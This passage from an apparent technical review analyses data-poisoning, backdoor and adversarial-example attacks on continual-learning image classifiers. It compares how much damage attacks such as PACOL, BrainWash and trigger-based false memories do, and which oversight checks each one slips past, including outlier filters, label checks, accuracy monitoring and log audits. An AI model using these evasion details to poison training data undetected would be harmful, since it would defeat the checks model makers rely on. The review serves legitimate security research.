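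Labels can also limit the match. When the new task has its own classes, a bedroom picture labelled "lamp" always pushes the model towards "lamp". Altered bedroom pictures can therefore weaken the answer "kettle", but they can't directly teach the model to say "toaster", the way a kettle mislabelled "toaster" does. This may be one reason label flipping does so much more damage.

Matching gradients at one moment also doesn't guarantee a match later in training. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) introduced gradient matching in *Witches' Brew* to make an ordinary classifier, trained from scratch, misclassify one chosen image. They prove that every training step lowers the attacker's loss if the poisoned gradients keep pointing at least partly in the attacker's direction and the victim's steps are small enough. Their strongest assumption is that this alignment lasts, because the attacker computes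 the poison for one fixed set of parameters. On CIFAR-10, they found that the alignment stayed positive throughout training on the poisoned data but not on clean data.

PACOL's attacker partly addresses this problem by simulating training on the poisoned pictures and readjusting them as the parameters change. The white-box attacker also knows the parameters from which the victim will start training on the new task, whereas someone attacking a model trained from scratch does not. However, Liu and Ditzler derive the matching condition for a single step with no penalty and no replay, so only experiments can show how well it works against a protected learner.

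### How much the target task lost

The table gives first-task accuracy, in per cent, for generative replay with 5% poison in each of the last two tasks. Split SVHN uses photographs of house numbers, divided into tasks of two digits each, as in Split MNIST. PACOL's budget was about 0.06.

| Data | Clean | White-box PACOL | Grey-box PACOL | Black-box PACOL | Label flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
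| Rotation MNIST | 93.3 | 83.4 | 85.0 | 87.0 | 16.5 |
| Split MNIST | 87.1 | 65.7 | 66.7 | 63.7 | 4.3 |
| Split SVHN | 71.0 | 59.8 | 61.8 | 58.8 | 14.7 |

White-box PACOL did about an eighth to a quarter as much damage as label flipping. On Split MNIST, most of its effect came from the first 1% of poison, which lowered accuracy to 71.9%.

The effect on Split CIFAR-10 was small, with 5% white-box poison lowering first-task accuracy by 2.7 points. With 1% poison, accuracy was 76.9% ± 0.9, compared with 78.3% ± 0.6 in the clean run. These 95% error bars overlap, as do those for 1% white-box poison on Split SVHN, so neither result is good evidence that the attack worked. Label flipping at 1% also left CIFAR-10 accuracy at 76.9%, so the subtlety of PACOL's changes can't be the only reason for its weak result there.

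The grey-box and black-box attackers train a surrogate on their own sample of the old task and use the surrogate to match gradients. Liu and Ditzler report that white-box attacks do the most damage, but the black-box version did slightly more on Split SVHN, as it did on Split MNIST, although the difference is within the error bars. On Split SVHN, the victim and the black-box surrogate even came from different network families, ResNet and VGG.

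Geiping and colleagues had much less success transferring poison between those two families. Poison made on a ResNet succeeded 45% of the time on the same architecture and 8% on a VGG network. Their goal was harder, though, because they needed one image to receive one particular wrong label, while PACOL only has to lower accuracy on a whole task.

Regularization-based methods lost a similar amount of first-task accuracy on Rotation MNIST, with 5% white-box poison and a larger budget of 0.1. Accuracy fell from 63.2% to 55.7% with EWC and from 64.8% to 52.3% with online EWC, which keeps one running estimate of importance instead of one per task. With Synaptic Intelligence (SI), which estimates importance during training, it fell from 54.5% to 42.4%.

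PACOL's forerunner also worked when the tasks had little in common. Li and Ditzler trained learners on handwritten digits, then pictures of clothing, then Japanese characters. Altering 15% of the data in the last two tasks lowered accuracy on the digits from 66.7% to 53.3% with EWC and from 66.0% to 54.6% with SI. They also tested altering 20%, but their figures for EWC and online EWC at that level are identical, including the error bars, so at least one set is probably a copying mistake.

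### Filtering out the poison

PACOL's main advantage over label flipping is that its examples are harder to detect. To test this, Liu and Ditzler poisoned 1% of a new task and used four standard filters to discard the most unusual 1% to 5% of its pictures. One filter discards the pictures farthest from the average of their class. A one-class SVM draws a boundary around the normal data, an isolation forest flags points that a few random splits can separate from the rest, and the local outlier factor flags points in unusually sparse neighbourhoods. Liu and Ditzler ran each filter on raw pixels, on features from the model trained on the first task, and on a two-dimensional t-SNE map of the data.

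The table shows the percentage of poisoned examples that each filter removed when it could discard 5% of the data. The digits are the 0s and 1s of Rotation MNIST.

| Data and filter | Flipped examples removed | PACOL examples removed |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, distance from class average, pixels | 98.5 | 7.8 |
| Digits, isolation forest, t-SNE map | 98.4 | 7.6 |
| Digits, one-class SVM, pixels | 67.1 | 17.9 |
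| Digits, local outlier factor, t-SNE map | 33.1 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-10, distance from class average, features | 57.6 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-10, isolation forest, features | 59.4 | 2.6 |
| CIFAR-10, one-class SVM, features | 52.9 | 57.7 |
| CIFAR-10, local outlier factor, features | 16.5 | 2.9 |

Against PACOL, most of these filters did little or no better than discarding 5% of the pictures at random, which would remove about 5% of the poison. Against label flipping, they removed nearly all the poisoned digits in the best cases, but never more than 60% of the poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures.

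The one-class SVM on CIFAR-10 features is an exception. It removed more than half of the PACOL examples, slightly more than it removed of the flipped ones. Even when it could discard only 1% of the data, it removed 33.7% of the PACOL examples. A maker can extract these features from its own earlier model. PACOL was easiest to filter on the data set where it did the least damage. All these results are counts of removed examples, and they don't measure how much accuracy the target task would keep if the learner trained on the rest.

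Li and Ditzler had earlier argued that their poison was hard to detect because it lay close to clean examples on a t-SNE map. This is weak evidence, because on CIFAR-10, filters using t-SNE maps removed at most 17.9% of the flipped pictures, while two filters using features removed well over half.

### An attacker who protects the other tasks

PACOL's matching condition doesn't mention the other tasks, so nothing in it requires the attacker to spare them. Han and colleagues add that requirement. Their attacker trains a small network to produce noise for each picture in the new task, and chooses the noise to maximize

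$$\sum_{(x,y)\,\in\,\text{target}}J(\tilde\theta,x,y)\;-\;\sum_{i\,\ne\,t,N}K_i(\tilde\theta,\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ and $\tilde\theta$ are the parameters before and after training on the poisoned new task, task $N$. The term $K_i$ measures how much this training changes the model's outputs on task $i$, so the attacker's objective penalizes changes on every old task except the target.

To compute these terms, the attacker needs the training data of every task and the learner's parameters and method. The BrainWash attacker, by contrast, has no data from earlier tasks. In the robot example, Han and colleagues' attacker would be someone who supplied the pictures for every room and kept copies.

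On permuted MNIST, where each of five tasks shuffles the pixels differently, targeting the first task with an attack budget of 0.2 lowered its accuracy from 90.3% to 60.1% with EWC and from 91.0% to 51.9% with SI. Random noise lowered it only to 86.6% with EWC and did not lower it with SI. Accuracy on the new task stayed within 1.3 points of the clean run.

The protective term clearly reduced forgetting on the other tasks. When the first task was the target, the attack on EWC added an average of 5.9 points of forgetting to the second, third and fourth tasks without the term and 0.7 with it. For SI, the figures were 5.1 and 1.5. Han and colleagues don't report the damage to the target without the term, so we can't tell how much sparing the other tasks weakens the attack on the target.

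### Did the other tasks escape?

These attacks are all claimed to leave the other tasks largely unaffected, which can be checked using the published accuracies. The table gives selectivity and its parts, in percentage points, for selected results. Negative damage means that accuracy rose. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Attack and learner | Data and target | Damage to target | Average damage to the rest | Selectivity | Largest loss on another task |
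|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box PACOL, 5%, generative replay | Rotation MNIST, first | 9.9 | −0.5 | 10.3 | 1.4 |
| The same | Split MNIST, first | 21.5 | −0.8 | 22.3 | 0.1 |
| The same | Split SVHN, first | 11.2 | −0.5 | 11.7 | 0.6 |
| Label flipping, 5%, generative replay | Rotation MNIST, first | 76.7 | 2.1 | 74.6 | 7.8 |
| The same | Split SVHN, first | 56.3 | 3.2 | 53.1 | 10.9 |
| Black-box PACOL, 5%, SI | Rotation MNIST, first | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
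| Li and Ditzler, 20%, SI | Rotation MNIST, first | 14.2 | 2.5 | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| Han and colleagues, EWC | Permuted MNIST, second | 38.7 | 0.3 | 38.4 | 0.8 |
| The same, SI | Permuted MNIST, second | 39.9 | 4.0 | 35.9 | 5.2 |
| The same, EWC | Split MNIST, first | 4.9 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 15.8 |
| The same, SI | Split MNIST, second | 4.8 | 0.8 | 3.9 | 13.8 |

The claim holds up well for white-box PACOL against generative replay. Replay may partly explain this, because the victim keeps rehearsing the tasks the attacker isn't targeting. Label flipping is also selective, since it damages its target so much, but on two of the data sets the second task also lost 8 to 11 points.

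The claim that an attack can single out one task is much weaker for regularization-based methods on Rotation MNIST. Black-box PACOL lowered SI's accuracy by 7.5 points on the target task and 7.0 on the second task, so an owner would see both tasks get worse by about the same amount. The earlier attack on SI lowered accuracy on the second task by more than half as much as on the first.

Han and colleagues' results on Split MNIST contradict their claim that the poison severely harms only the target. They ran four attacks, covering two learners and two targets, and in three of them another task lost more accuracy than the target. Selectivity was still positive in all four, partly because accuracy on the third task rose, by as much as 12 points with SI. They attribute the instability to digits that share shapes, such as 1 and 7, which fits the warning by Jagielski and colleagues about groups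 that are hard to separate. Shuffling the pixels removes much of that overlap, so permuted MNIST is an unusually favourable case for a selective attacker. The Split MNIST learners also performed poorly before the attack. EWC scored 12.5% on the third task with clean data, which leaves little room to measure damage.

Another reason for caution is that Liu and Ditzler always target the first task, as do Li and Ditzler, and both papers treat that choice as arbitrary. Ordinary forgetting often hurts the oldest task most, so any disturbance might appear to single it out. In the forerunner's results for SI on Rotation MNIST, damage falls from 14.2 points on the oldest task to 8.4, 1.8 and then almost none on successively newer tasks. A fragile first task could produce that pattern even if the attack were not aimed at it.

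Two results are hard to explain in this way. On Split SVHN with generative replay, the second task had lower clean accuracy than the first, yet white-box PACOL lowered accuracy only on the first. When Han and colleagues targeted the second task on permuted MNIST with EWC, its accuracy fell by 38.7 points, while accuracy on the older first task rose slightly. An attacker can therefore choose which task fails, at least on small images and when the tasks overlap little.

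Each of these attackers needs examples of the task to be forgotten. The supplier in the experiments by Pawlak and colleagues has none, so it can't choose which task the damage affects. An attacker with the learner's parameters might be able to recover substitute examples, using those for one old task to attack it and those for the other tasks to protect them, but Abbasi and colleagues aimed BrainWash only at all the earlier tasks together.

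## What staying imperceptible requires

Researchers who attack continual learners often call their poison "stealthy" or "imperceptible", but they don't all mean the same thing. Liu and Ditzler call PACOL's examples stealthy because they are hard to pick out of the training data. For Kang and colleagues, an attack is stealthy if the model still scores well on the task it has just learned. Umer and Polikar mean that a person can't see the trigger. An attack can have any one of these properties without the others, so we learn little from the word "stealthy" unless we know who is looking for the attack and what they are examining.

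### Six observers

At least six people or programs might notice that something is wrong with the robot's bedroom training.

| Observer | The attack passes if | What the check requires | Can the maker do it without old data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person viewing the new pictures | Altered pictures look ordinary | The new pictures | Yes |
| A person checking labels | Every label fits its picture | The new pictures and their labels | Yes |
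| An outlier filter | Poisoned pictures don't stand out from the rest | New data that are mostly clean | Yes |
| A trainer watching new-task accuracy | Accuracy is about what clean data would give | Clean test pictures of the new task | Yes, if a trusted source supplies them |
| A user of the other old tasks | The tasks that the attacker didn't target still work | Test pictures of those tasks, or people using them | Only through users' complaints |
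| An auditor reading training logs | Losses, parameter changes and class counts look normal | The logs, and some idea of what is normal | Yes |

Deleting the kitchen and living-room pictures rules out only one of these six checks, but that check is the only one that measures forgetting directly. The other five look for signs of tampering in the new data or in the training run. People who use the failing task will notice the failure whatever the attack, but by the time they complain, the maker may have deleted the data needed to repair it.

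Checking labels by hand is slow but effective. If 1% of the labels are wrong, a person who checks 100 random pictures has a 63% chance of seeing at least one wrong label, and a 95% chance after checking 300. Untampered data also contain mistakes, so one wrong label is weak evidence of an attack. Clean-label attacks pass this check because their poisoned examples are correctly labeled.

An outlier filter compares each picture with the others, so it works only if most of them are clean. Pawlak and colleagues point out that most standard defences assume only a small fraction of the data is poisoned, while a supplier to a continual learner may control all the data for a task. If the supplier alters every bedroom picture in the same way, the alteration doesn't make any of them an outlier.

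A trainer can measure new-task accuracy on pictures held back from the supplier's delivery, but those pictures may contain the same poison, as they did in the blur experiments. Clean pictures from another source would make the check much stronger.

An attacker who wants only one task to fail has to leave the other old tasks intact, or their users may notice. PACOL mostly did this on digit datasets, but on Split CIFAR-10, 5% white-box poisoning lowered performance on the second task by 4.4 points and on the target task by only 2.7.

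It is hard for an auditor to know what normal logs look like for a task the robot has never learned. Hu and Duan note that poison that shifts the average of the data can be statistically indistinguishable from a genuine change of task. Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani (2026) found in *Amnesia* that a biased choice of which stored examples to replay can increase forgetting while the logged class statistics look normal.

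### Pixel budgets on one scale

Papers on perturbation attacks usually address only the first observer, the person viewing the pictures, by setting a perturbation budget. Papers write this budget in different ways. Image files normally store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so multiplying a budget by 255 gives the largest change in levels.

| Where the budget appears | Published value | Levels out of 255 |
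|---|---|---|
| Umer and Polikar, faint trigger on colour photographs | 0.01 | About 3 |
| Umer and Polikar, faint trigger on digits | 0.03 | About 8 |
| A common choice in evasion research | 8/255 | 8 |
| PACOL against generative replay | 16/255 | 16 |
| PACOL against regularization-based methods | 25.5/255 | About 26 |
| BrainWash, smaller budget | 0.1 | About 26 |
| BrainWash, larger budget | 0.3 | About 77 |

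With a budget of 8 levels, an attacker can change a mid-grey pixel from 128 to any value between 120 and 136, while BrainWash's larger budget allows any value between 51 (dark grey) and 205 (light grey).

The budget is only a proxy for what people see, because it limits the largest change to any one pixel but doesn't account for how many pixels change, whether the changes form a pattern, or what the picture shows where they occur. A faint straight line is easier to see on a plain wall than on a patterned carpet, even if the pixels change by the same amount.

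A large pixel change can also be invisible. Take a row of pixels that crosses a sharp edge from black to white:

$$0,\;0,\;0,\;1,\;1,\;1$$

If the picture shifts one pixel to the left, the third pixel goes from 0 to 1. That is the largest change possible and exceeds every budget in the table, but hardly anyone would notice the shift in a photograph.

An attack with a modest budget can still be visible. Umer and Polikar mark pictures with a faint frame around the edge. They use a weaker mark for colour photographs than for digits, because even slight changes to coloured pixels are easy to see. They show one CIFAR-10 picture with the frame at strength 0.01, which they call imperceptible, and at 0.1, which they call perceptible.

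The visible frame changes pixels by up to about 26 levels, the same as BrainWash's smaller budget. This is a good reason not to assume that BrainWash's perturbations are invisible, particularly at 77 levels. It doesn't prove that people could see them, because a frame is a regular shape and probably easier to spot than scattered changes of the same size.

None of these researchers reports a test on human viewers. Abbasi and colleagues write that the limit on the size of the noise ensures it is inconspicuous. Liu and Ditzler say their perturbations easily fool human vision, and support this with sample pictures. Kang and colleagues also rely on samples. *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models* cites Gustav Fechner's 1860 book on the psychology of perception to support the claim that people can't see a change of 0.03.

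A simple test would be to mix clean and altered pictures and ask people to sort them. The result would depend on how large the pictures appeared on screen and whether viewers could see the original beside each one. The robot's maker has no originals, which helps the attacker. But it does have thousands of pictures from the same source, and a pattern that is invisible in one picture may become obvious when it appears in all of them.

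### Blur, which is visible but looks innocent

Anyone can see the stronger forms of the blur used by Pawlak and colleagues, but the blur doesn't need to be hidden because blurred photographs are common. A home robot with a dirty lens, for example, would produce many of them.

Blur also shows how badly a pixel budget can misjudge a picture. If each pixel in the row above becomes the average of itself and its two neighbours, the row becomes

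$$0,\;0,\;0.33,\;0.67,\;1,\;1$$

and the two middle pixels have each changed by 0.33, or about 85 levels. This mild softening of an edge exceeds BrainWash's larger budget. Yet a slightly soft photograph looks like an ordinary photograph, while scattered changes of 77 levels could look like heavy grain or interference.

The person viewing the pictures may therefore see the alteration clearly and still accept it, as long as the attacker chooses one with an innocent explanation.

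The uniform attack is easier to mistake for an accident than the bait is. A faulty camera would blur every bedroom picture, as the uniform attack does, but it would not blur all the pillows and leave all the lamps sharp, as the bait does. A reviewer would probably miss this difference when looking at one picture at a time but would see it at once with the two classes side by side, so whether the reviewer catches the bait can depend on how the software displays the folder.

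Pawlak and colleagues treat the severity of the corruption, which has five levels, as the attacker's budget. The mildest level would arouse the least suspicion, but it barely harmed other tasks.

### False memories from a faint trigger

Umer and Polikar come closest to making the pixel change itself invisible. Their backdoor attack uses the faint frame as its trigger. They call the result a false memory, by analogy with people who remember events that never happened.

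Poisoning just 1% of the last task's training data was enough to cut EWC's accuracy on the first task of Rotation MNIST from 88% to 10% when the test pictures carried the frame. Accuracy on the other four tasks stayed the same to the nearest percentage point. The attacker wanted everything classified as "0" and left the real 0s, about a tenth of the digits, unmarked. These account for the remaining 10%, so nearly every marked picture received the wrong label.

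With generative replay, accuracy on first-task pictures fell from 63% to 14% on Split SVHN and from 81% to 40% on Split CIFAR-10. No other task lost more than 4 points. Each task had two classes, and the attacker again marked only one of them.

In the 2021 version of the attack, the attacker poisoned all four later tasks, and EWC's accuracy on marked Rotation MNIST pictures fell to 9.7%. Poisoning just one of them did essentially as much harm. This helps an attacker who worries about auditors, since the other three tasks can stay clean.

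These figures describe errors on marked pictures, so they don't show forgetting in the sense used here. Neither paper reports the accuracy on unmarked first-task pictures after the attack. In the earlier experiment with a visible grey square, that accuracy did not fall. This makes the attack harder to notice, because the model performs the old task as well as before until the attacker uses the trigger.

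Someone checking labels is much more likely to catch the poisoned pictures than someone looking for odd pixels, because every poisoned picture has a wrong label. In an attack on generative replay, the poisoned pictures also come from the old task, so the maker would find a few mislabeled kitchen pictures in the bedroom folder. Making the frame fainter doesn't hide the wrong labels or the misplaced pictures, so "imperceptible" fairly describes the trigger but not the poisoned example as a whole.

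### High accuracy now, forgetting later

Kang and colleagues worry most about a trainer who monitors accuracy on the new task. A poor score on the current task raises suspicion immediately, while the trainer still has its data. If the model fails at that task only after the next one begins, the trainer no longer has the data.

The attack can delay the harm because every mislabelled picture carries a trigger. During the current task, the model learns wrong answers only for pictures with triggers, so it does well on clean test pictures. The damage comes later, when the generator replays pictures with the wrong labels but without most of the triggers.

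Kang and colleagues trained a program to recognize triggers and ran it on the generator's imitations to measure how often the trigger was lost. A fixed white square appeared in the imitations about as often as in the training pictures, but a trigger that varied with each picture appeared in only about 40% of the imitations, even when 90% of the training pictures carried it.

On Split MNIST, accuracy on each new task reached nearly 100% before later training lowered it. Forgetting was even worse on Split CIFAR-10, where accuracy on past tasks fell to zero, as it did without replay. Accuracy on the current task also matched the level reached without replay. However, even on clean data, replay had only partly protected the old CIFAR-10 tasks, so there was less accuracy to lose.

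The trainer sees nothing wrong, but someone checking the labels would. In the main tests, the attacker mislabels a quarter of each task's pictures, so a person who checked ten at random would have a 94% chance of finding at least one wrong label. Kang and colleagues call the poisoned pictures inconspicuous, but the samples they show are from before the attacker changes the labels.

They tested an outlier filter, but only on the generator's imitations. It helped a little, but accuracy on past tasks still fell below 50%. The same filter easily removed clean pictures with flipped labels. The imitations were harder to filter because the generator had turned the triggers into something like random noise, which lowered the quality of the pictures. The test doesn't show whether a filter would catch the poison in the supplier's original delivery.

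The maker could also notice the attack by looking at the imitations. Kang and colleagues found that many of the poisoned generator's pictures labelled "1" showed other digits. The maker doesn't need old data to see this, but would miss it by checking only accuracy on the current task.

### Strength against detectability

A few small changes usually move the model's parameters only a little. To do more damage, an attacker can make larger changes, alter more pictures or use wrong labels, but each of these makes the attack easier for some observer to detect. Label flipping, for instance, did far more harm than PACOL, but most of the filters also removed far more of its examples.

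BrainWash shows the cost of larger changes. The table gives results for EWC under the reckless attack, in percentage points, compared with clean training.

| Data | Largest change in levels | Forgetting added | New-task accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | 26 | 19.2 | 28.5 |
| miniImageNet | 77 | 30.5 | 34.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 26 | 6.7 | 17.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 77 | 25.5 | 36.8 |

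Tripling the budget increased forgetting on both data sets, but it also made the alteration easier to see and lowered new-task accuracy further. A larger budget therefore makes the attack easier to detect, both for someone inspecting the data and for someone monitoring new-task accuracy. The cautious version of the attack reduces the accuracy loss in most cases but does not remove it.

Some of the extra damage at the larger budget comes from the size of the perturbation rather than the attack's design. On miniImageNet, random noise also became more harmful at the larger budget, and the attack's advantage over it fell from 21.6 points of forgetting to 19.8. On Tiny ImageNet, the advantage grew from 7.8 points to 18.6.

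Attackers can sometimes avoid the trade-off between stealth and damage. Pawlak and colleagues built a detector that compares the model before and after each task. On CIFAR-100, with one choice of threshold, it caught 80% of the uniform blur attacks but only 60% of the bait attacks, though the two lowered total accuracy by similar amounts (9.7 and 8.9 points). The bait was harder to detect because it altered only half of the classes.

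Attackers can also choose which observer is most likely to notice them. Umer and Polikar's attacker uses wrong labels but keeps the mark nearly invisible and poisons only a very small share of the data. Kang and colleagues' attacker accepts many wrong labels to keep new-task accuracy high. BrainWash keeps every label correct but reduces performance on the new task. A maker who runs only one of the six checks will miss any attack that only the other checks can detect.

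The last table compares the main attacks on all six checks. Each row describes one published set-up, because results vary with the data and the learner. The rows for PACOL and label flipping use 5% poison against generative replay on Rotation MNIST, but their filter results come from tests with 1% poison on two of the digits. The filter entries give the best result for any filter that could discard 5% of the data. Accuracy losses are in percentage points, measured on clean pictures, which the maker may not have.

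| Attack | Viewer: size of the change | Label checker: wrong labels | Outlier filter: poison removed | Trainer: new-task accuracy lost | Other users: largest loss on an old task not targeted | Auditor: attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umer and Polikar, EWC, Rotation MNIST | About 8 levels | 1% | No test | 0 | 0 | No test |
| Kang and colleagues, Split MNIST | Up to 5% of pixels | 25% | No test on the supplied pictures | Near 0 | All old tasks are targets | No test |
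| Cautious BrainWash, smaller budget, EWC, CIFAR-100 | About 26 levels | 0 | No test | 9.5 | All old tasks are targets | No test |
| Cautious BrainWash, larger budget, EWC, CIFAR-100 | About 77 levels | 0 | No test | 26.1 | All old tasks are targets | No test |
| White-box PACOL | 16 levels | 0 | 18% | None (rose by 2.3) | 1.4 | No test |
| Label flipping | 0 | 5% | 98% | 0.9 | 7.8 | No test |
| Bait blur, LwF, CIFAR-100 | Plainly visible | 0 | No test | 26.7 | About 7, averaged over earlier tasks | 60% |

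## Transferability when the model keeps changing

Attackers often can't develop an attack using the exact model they want to harm. Someone who wants the robot to fail in the kitchen might have only a similar network, or a copy of the robot's network from before its bedroom training. Transferability is the ability of an attack developed on such a substitute to work on the target model.

### Another model, an unknown method, a later stage

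Transferability can mean three things. Most often it means that the attacker builds an attack on one model and uses it on another, as PACOL's weaker attackers did with their surrogates. An attack can also transfer to a learning method the attacker doesn't know, as BrainWash does by ignoring whatever penalty the maker adds. Finally, the attacker may have the right model and method, but the model has learned more tasks since the attacker copied it, so the attack has to work on a later stage of the model.

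A fixed model has only one version, so the question of whether an attack transfers to a later stage hardly arises. If the developer trains a replacement from scratch, the attacker faces a different model. The stages of a continual learner are more closely related, because each starts from the parameters of the previous one and the learning method is designed to preserve what the old tasks rely on. An old attack therefore has a reasonable chance of surviving, although each round of training may undo it.

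An evasion attack transfers if a picture altered to fool an early stage of the model also fools the current one. A backdoor transfers if its trigger still works after later training on clean data. Poison meant to cause forgetting transfers if it still works on a learner that has trained further since the attacker computed it. BrainWash and white-box PACOL both assume an up-to-date copy of the parameters, so their results don't cover an attacker whose copy is several tasks old. There is better evidence that the damage lasts once it is done. In Pawlak and colleagues' bait attack on CIFAR-10, performance on the earlier tasks had still not recovered after the learner trained on two more clean tasks.

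### Old tasks under attack at test time

Early work used evasion attacks on the current model, without transfer. In *Susceptibility of Continual Learning Against Adversarial Attacks* (2023, first released in 2022), Khan, Zaidi and colleagues trained eight kinds of continual learner on MNIST and ran three standard evasion attacks on them. The fast gradient sign method cut EWC's average accuracy from 98.5% to 23.6% in the task-incremental setting, and iCaRL's from 90.4% to 0.5% in the class-incremental setting. They also report that old tasks were easier to attack than new ones.

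If that is right, old tasks are vulnerable to both forgetting and altered inputs. But the evidence is thin, because Khan and colleagues show the effect only in plots, and their tables average over all the tasks. Some of the attacks also seem to have run well below full strength. Projected gradient descent, normally the stronger attack, left EWC at 63.1% accuracy. A third attack, Carlini–Wagner, barely harmed any task-incremental learner when any wrong answer counted as success, yet it lowered EWC's accuracy to 77.6% when it aimed at particular wrong answers. The attack should do at least as well when any error counts.

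Forgetting might explain part of the pattern, because a model that has half forgotten a task may classify that task's pictures by a narrow margin. In the task-incremental tests, forgetting can't have caused many outright errors, because five of the seven learners still scored above 98% on clean pictures.

### Perturbations built on an early stage

Kim and Lee were, as far as they know, the first to test transfer between stages. Their attacker has a copy of the learner from an early stage, uses it to alter test pictures, and shows those pictures to the final stage. In the robot example, the attacker would copy the robot's parameters after it learned the kitchen and wait until it had learned every other room. Kim and Lee measure success as the share of pictures that the final stage classifies correctly when clean and wrongly when altered.

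The main test divided CIFAR-100 into ten stages of ten classes and let the attacks change each pixel value by up to 8 levels out of 255. It covered four class-incremental methods that keep stored examples: iCaRL, ER-ACE, its close relative ER-AML, and GDumb. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, of the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step, and AutoAttack, a standard set of four stronger attacks.

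| Learner | Attack | Built on stage 1 | Built on stage 5 | Built on stage 9 | Built on the final stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | One-step | 69.7 | 77.3 | 82.2 | 83.6 |
| iCaRL | AutoAttack | 64.8 | 64.6 | 66.3 | 92.8 |
| GDumb | One-step | 70.1 | 70.8 | 97.2 | 80.2 |
| GDumb | AutoAttack | 11.0 | 53.3 | 72.7 | 96.8 |
| ER-ACE | One-step | 83.6 | 80.6 | 79.3 | 79.5 |
| ER-ACE | AutoAttack | 44.3 | 36.3 | 48.7 | 86.2 |
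| ER-AML | One-step | 73.2 | 72.0 | 73.1 | 74.5 |
| ER-AML | AutoAttack | 27.3 | 32.7 | 37.5 | 83.5 |

Against iCaRL, the one-step attack still succeeded 69.7% of the time when it used a copy of the model that was nine stages old, compared with 83.6% when it attacked the final stage directly. (The paper's text attributes these two figures to GDumb, but its table lists them under iCaRL.) AutoAttack lost far more when it used the copy from stage 1, keeping about half of its direct success against ER-ACE and about a ninth against GDumb.

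AutoAttack is the stronger attack but transfers worse. One plausible reason is that it keeps the first altered picture that fools the model it is attacking. That picture may have only just crossed the boundary between two classes, so a small change to the model can put it back on the correct side. The one-step attack instead changes pixels by the full budget, even when a smaller change would fool the model.

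The columns aren't directly comparable, however, because each one uses a different set of classes. An attack built on stage 1 is scored only on pictures from the first ten classes, while the direct attack is scored on all 100. Suppose the direct attack on iCaRL fools the model on 95% of pictures from the first ten classes and about 82% of the rest, which would still average 83.6%. Using the old copy would then have lowered the attack's success rate by 25 points, not 14. With ER-ACE, the one-step attack did better from stage 1 than directly, which is hard to interpret when the pictures differ. Scoring the direct attack on the first ten classes alone would show how much an attacker loses by having an old copy. The tables also don't include results for random noise of the same size, so we can't tell how often any disturbance would have changed the model's predictions on these pictures.

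Transfer was much weaker on Split MNIST, except with iCaRL, where the one-step attack succeeded 77.4% of the time using the model from the first of five stages and 95.3% of the time when applied directly. With the other three methods, the attack from the first stage succeeded between 2% and 9% of the time. But even the direct attack succeeded only 13% to 16% of the time, despite a budget of 0.3 per pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues did far more damage to ordinary MNIST classifiers with a smaller budget. The low transfer figures therefore partly reflect how rarely these attacks fooled the learners at all, which the paper doesn't explain.

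### Why an old perturbation still works

Kim and Lee propose two causes: successive stages resemble each other, and the model becomes more sensitive to small changes in its input as it learns more classes.

The two-weight model shows how both could operate. Its weights are (1, 0) after the old task and (1, 1) after clean training on the new one. An attacker with the earlier copy and a budget of 0.2 changes the old input from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0). Changing the second coordinate would not affect that copy's output, because its second weight is 0. Training on the new task did not change the first weight, so the later model also predicts 0.8 for this input and the error of 0.2 carries over in full. The later model is also easier to attack directly, because its second weight is no longer 0. An attacker with the later copy can use (0.8, −0.2) and cause an error of 0.4.

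For the real networks trained on Split MNIST, Kim and Lee compared each stage with the final one by the angle between their parameters and by how similarly they represent pictures from the first task. The more alike the two stages were, the larger the share of its direct success an attack kept. But each learner provides only a handful of stages, and anything else that changes steadily from stage to stage would produce the same correlation.

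They measured sensitivity by how fast the loss changes with the input and how sharply it curves with the last layer's weights. Both measures grew from stage to stage on Split MNIST, which they attribute to the finer boundaries a model needs to separate more classes.

They then tested whether similarity could be the whole explanation. If it were, attacks would transfer equally well from stage 4 to stage 5 and from stage 5 to stage 4, because the similarity is the same in both directions. Projected gradient descent attacks on Split MNIST did not transfer equally well.

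| Learner | Built on stage 4, used on stage 5 | Built on stage 5, used on stage 4 |
|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 94.1 | 84.3 |
| GDumb | 10.9 | 4.7 |
| ER-ACE | 11.8 | 10.8 |
| ER-AML | 12.7 | 9.4 |

Transfer to the later stage was stronger for all four learners, although the gap for ER-ACE is one point and the paper gives no measure of spread. This is decent evidence that something besides similarity matters, but weaker evidence that sensitivity grows, because reversing the direction changes both the model that produces the perturbation and the model that receives it. The stage 4 model might produce perturbations that transfer better.

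Similarity also explains the CIFAR-100 results poorly. If closeness to the final stage determined how well an attack worked, attacks built on stage 9 should clearly beat those built on stage 1. With the one-step attack, stage 9 was clearly better for iCaRL and GDumb, but it made no difference for ER-AML and was slightly worse for ER-ACE.

### Any error, or one chosen error

Three months later, *Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported a result that seems to show the opposite. Perturbations built on the first stage usually stopped working as the model learned more classes. One typical recent attack stayed above 20% success for no more than 30 new classes.

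The two groups define success differently. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a kettle so that the robot labels it a toaster, and after its bedroom training the robot labels the same picture a lamp. Kim and Lee would count this as a success because the answer is still wrong, but Liu and colleagues would count it as a failure because their attacker wanted "toaster". Liu's group leaves out attacks that accept any error, on the grounds that a sufficient perturbation already misleads updated models. The findings are therefore compatible. An old perturbation often still causes a wrong classification, but learning new classes moves the boundaries between classes, so the model puts the picture in a class the attacker didn't intend.

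The difference can be large, as with iCaRL on CIFAR-100. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a standard gradient attack aimed at one chosen class succeeded 17.9% of the time on average across the stages, with a budget of 32 levels. Kim and Lee's one-step attack from stage 1 caused some error 69.7% of the time on the final stage, with a quarter of that budget. The comparison is rough because Liu and colleagues require a single perturbation that works on every picture, which is harder, whereas Kim and Lee compute a new one for each picture.

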